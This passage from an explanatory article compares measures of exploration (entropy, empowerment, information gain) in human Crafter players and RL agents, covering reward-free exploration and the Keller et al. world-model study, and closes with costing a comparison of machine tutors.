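Human players with higher entropy and empowerment made more progress, but those with higher information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can get a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. Entropy rose quickly then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, which suggests that seeing new things matters most early on and gaining control matters more later. Lidayan and colleagues largely avoided the camera problem by describing each situation by what the player was facing and carrying, and any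 improvement in health or supplies.

People who are given no goal may still have one when they explore. Some children talked to themselves while playing, saying things like "I need meat!". Among the ten who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often tended to make more progress, with a correlation of 0.8. Ten children are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

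People also don't always seek out what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 volunteers learned about four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. They turned over cards without pay for an unpredictable number of turns, not yet knowing which colour would earn money. They were then told the colour and had to pick the deck on each table with more of it. While exploring, they usually chose the table they were less certain about. But when they knew very little about both tables on offer, which happened on about a fifth of turns, they preferred the more familiar one. They decided faster this way and learned no less. These choices would count as mistakes under an exploration measure that rewards only seeking uncertainty.

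### Gathering data first and choosing a reward later

The card players had to gather information that would be useful whichever colour turned out to pay. Researchers call the machine version *reward-free exploration*. In the first phase, the agent explores and records what each action leads to in each situation. In the second, someone supplies a reward function, and a program uses the records to work out a good policy. If people later change the reward function, the program can reuse the same records.

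A hospital can record how often each treatment leads to death, no change and recovery before anyone agrees on how bad it is to leave a patient unchanged. If, for each treatment, these estimates place at most 2 patients in 100 in the wrong group, the hospital's estimate of the treatment's average value will be off by at most 0.02, whatever values between 0 and 1 it later gives the three outcomes. The treatment that looks best will then have an average value at most 0.04 below that of the treatment that is actually best.

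An agent that explores without a reward will still need one to choose a treatment. It also has to try every treatment often enough to learn its effects, including any that turn out to be deadly, whereas an agent that knew the reward could stop trying those early. Reward-free exploration therefore suits simulators and tasks in which mistakes made while learning do little harm.

Checking how useful the collected experience is for real tasks is a better test of exploration than measuring entropy alone. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 intrinsic rewards. Each agent explored without the task's reward and built a *world model*, which predicts what its actions will lead to. The researchers then used the task's reward to train a policy inside the world model.

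On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the agents did as well as one trained on the task's reward from the start. In a version of Crafter, the best reached only 51 per cent of that level. After another 500,000 steps of practice there with the reward, the best agent scored 15.8, while an agent with no earlier training scored 5.9. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent had explored with Never Give Up, a method that rewards situations that are new compared with both the recent past and everything the agent has ever seen.

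Keller and colleagues got the best results overall from intrinsic rewards based on curiosity, such as the error in the agent's own predictions. No single method was best everywhere, and many of those based on entropy or control lost their advantage in the Crafter tests. Lidayan and colleagues found that entropy and empowerment correlated with progress and information gain did not, but they measured what people had achieved by the end of play. Keller and colleagues rewarded agents for exploring in a certain way and tested what they could do afterwards. The two sets of findings can differ without conflicting, because a quantity that rises when people explore well isn't necessarily a good one to maximise.

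The result still depends on which tasks the researchers choose for the second phase. One way of exploring might prepare an agent better for walking and running, and another for making tools. To name an overall winner, someone has to decide how much each task counts, as the organisers of the Minecraft competitions did.

### Using both on one problem

Suppose a school wants to compare two exploration methods for training a machine tutor. Judges could make 100 comparisons between the two tutors' lessons at each of ten points during training. At the 2022 rate this would cost about $4,870, and each tutor's share of wins at each point would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The school would know which tutor the judges preferred at each stage, which the Minecraft competitions never measured. It still wouldn't know whether a small lead late in training made up for terrible lessons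 early on.

Entropy and empowerment can't show which tutor teaches better, because a tutor that confuses its pupils in a new way every day might score highly on both. But they can help explain why a tutor has stopped improving. A fall in entropy would suggest that it has stopped trying new things. Steady entropy with low empowerment would suggest that it is still trying new things, but that they make little difference to the class. The school could check this from its records without paying a judge, and would then have a better idea of which part of the exploration method to change.
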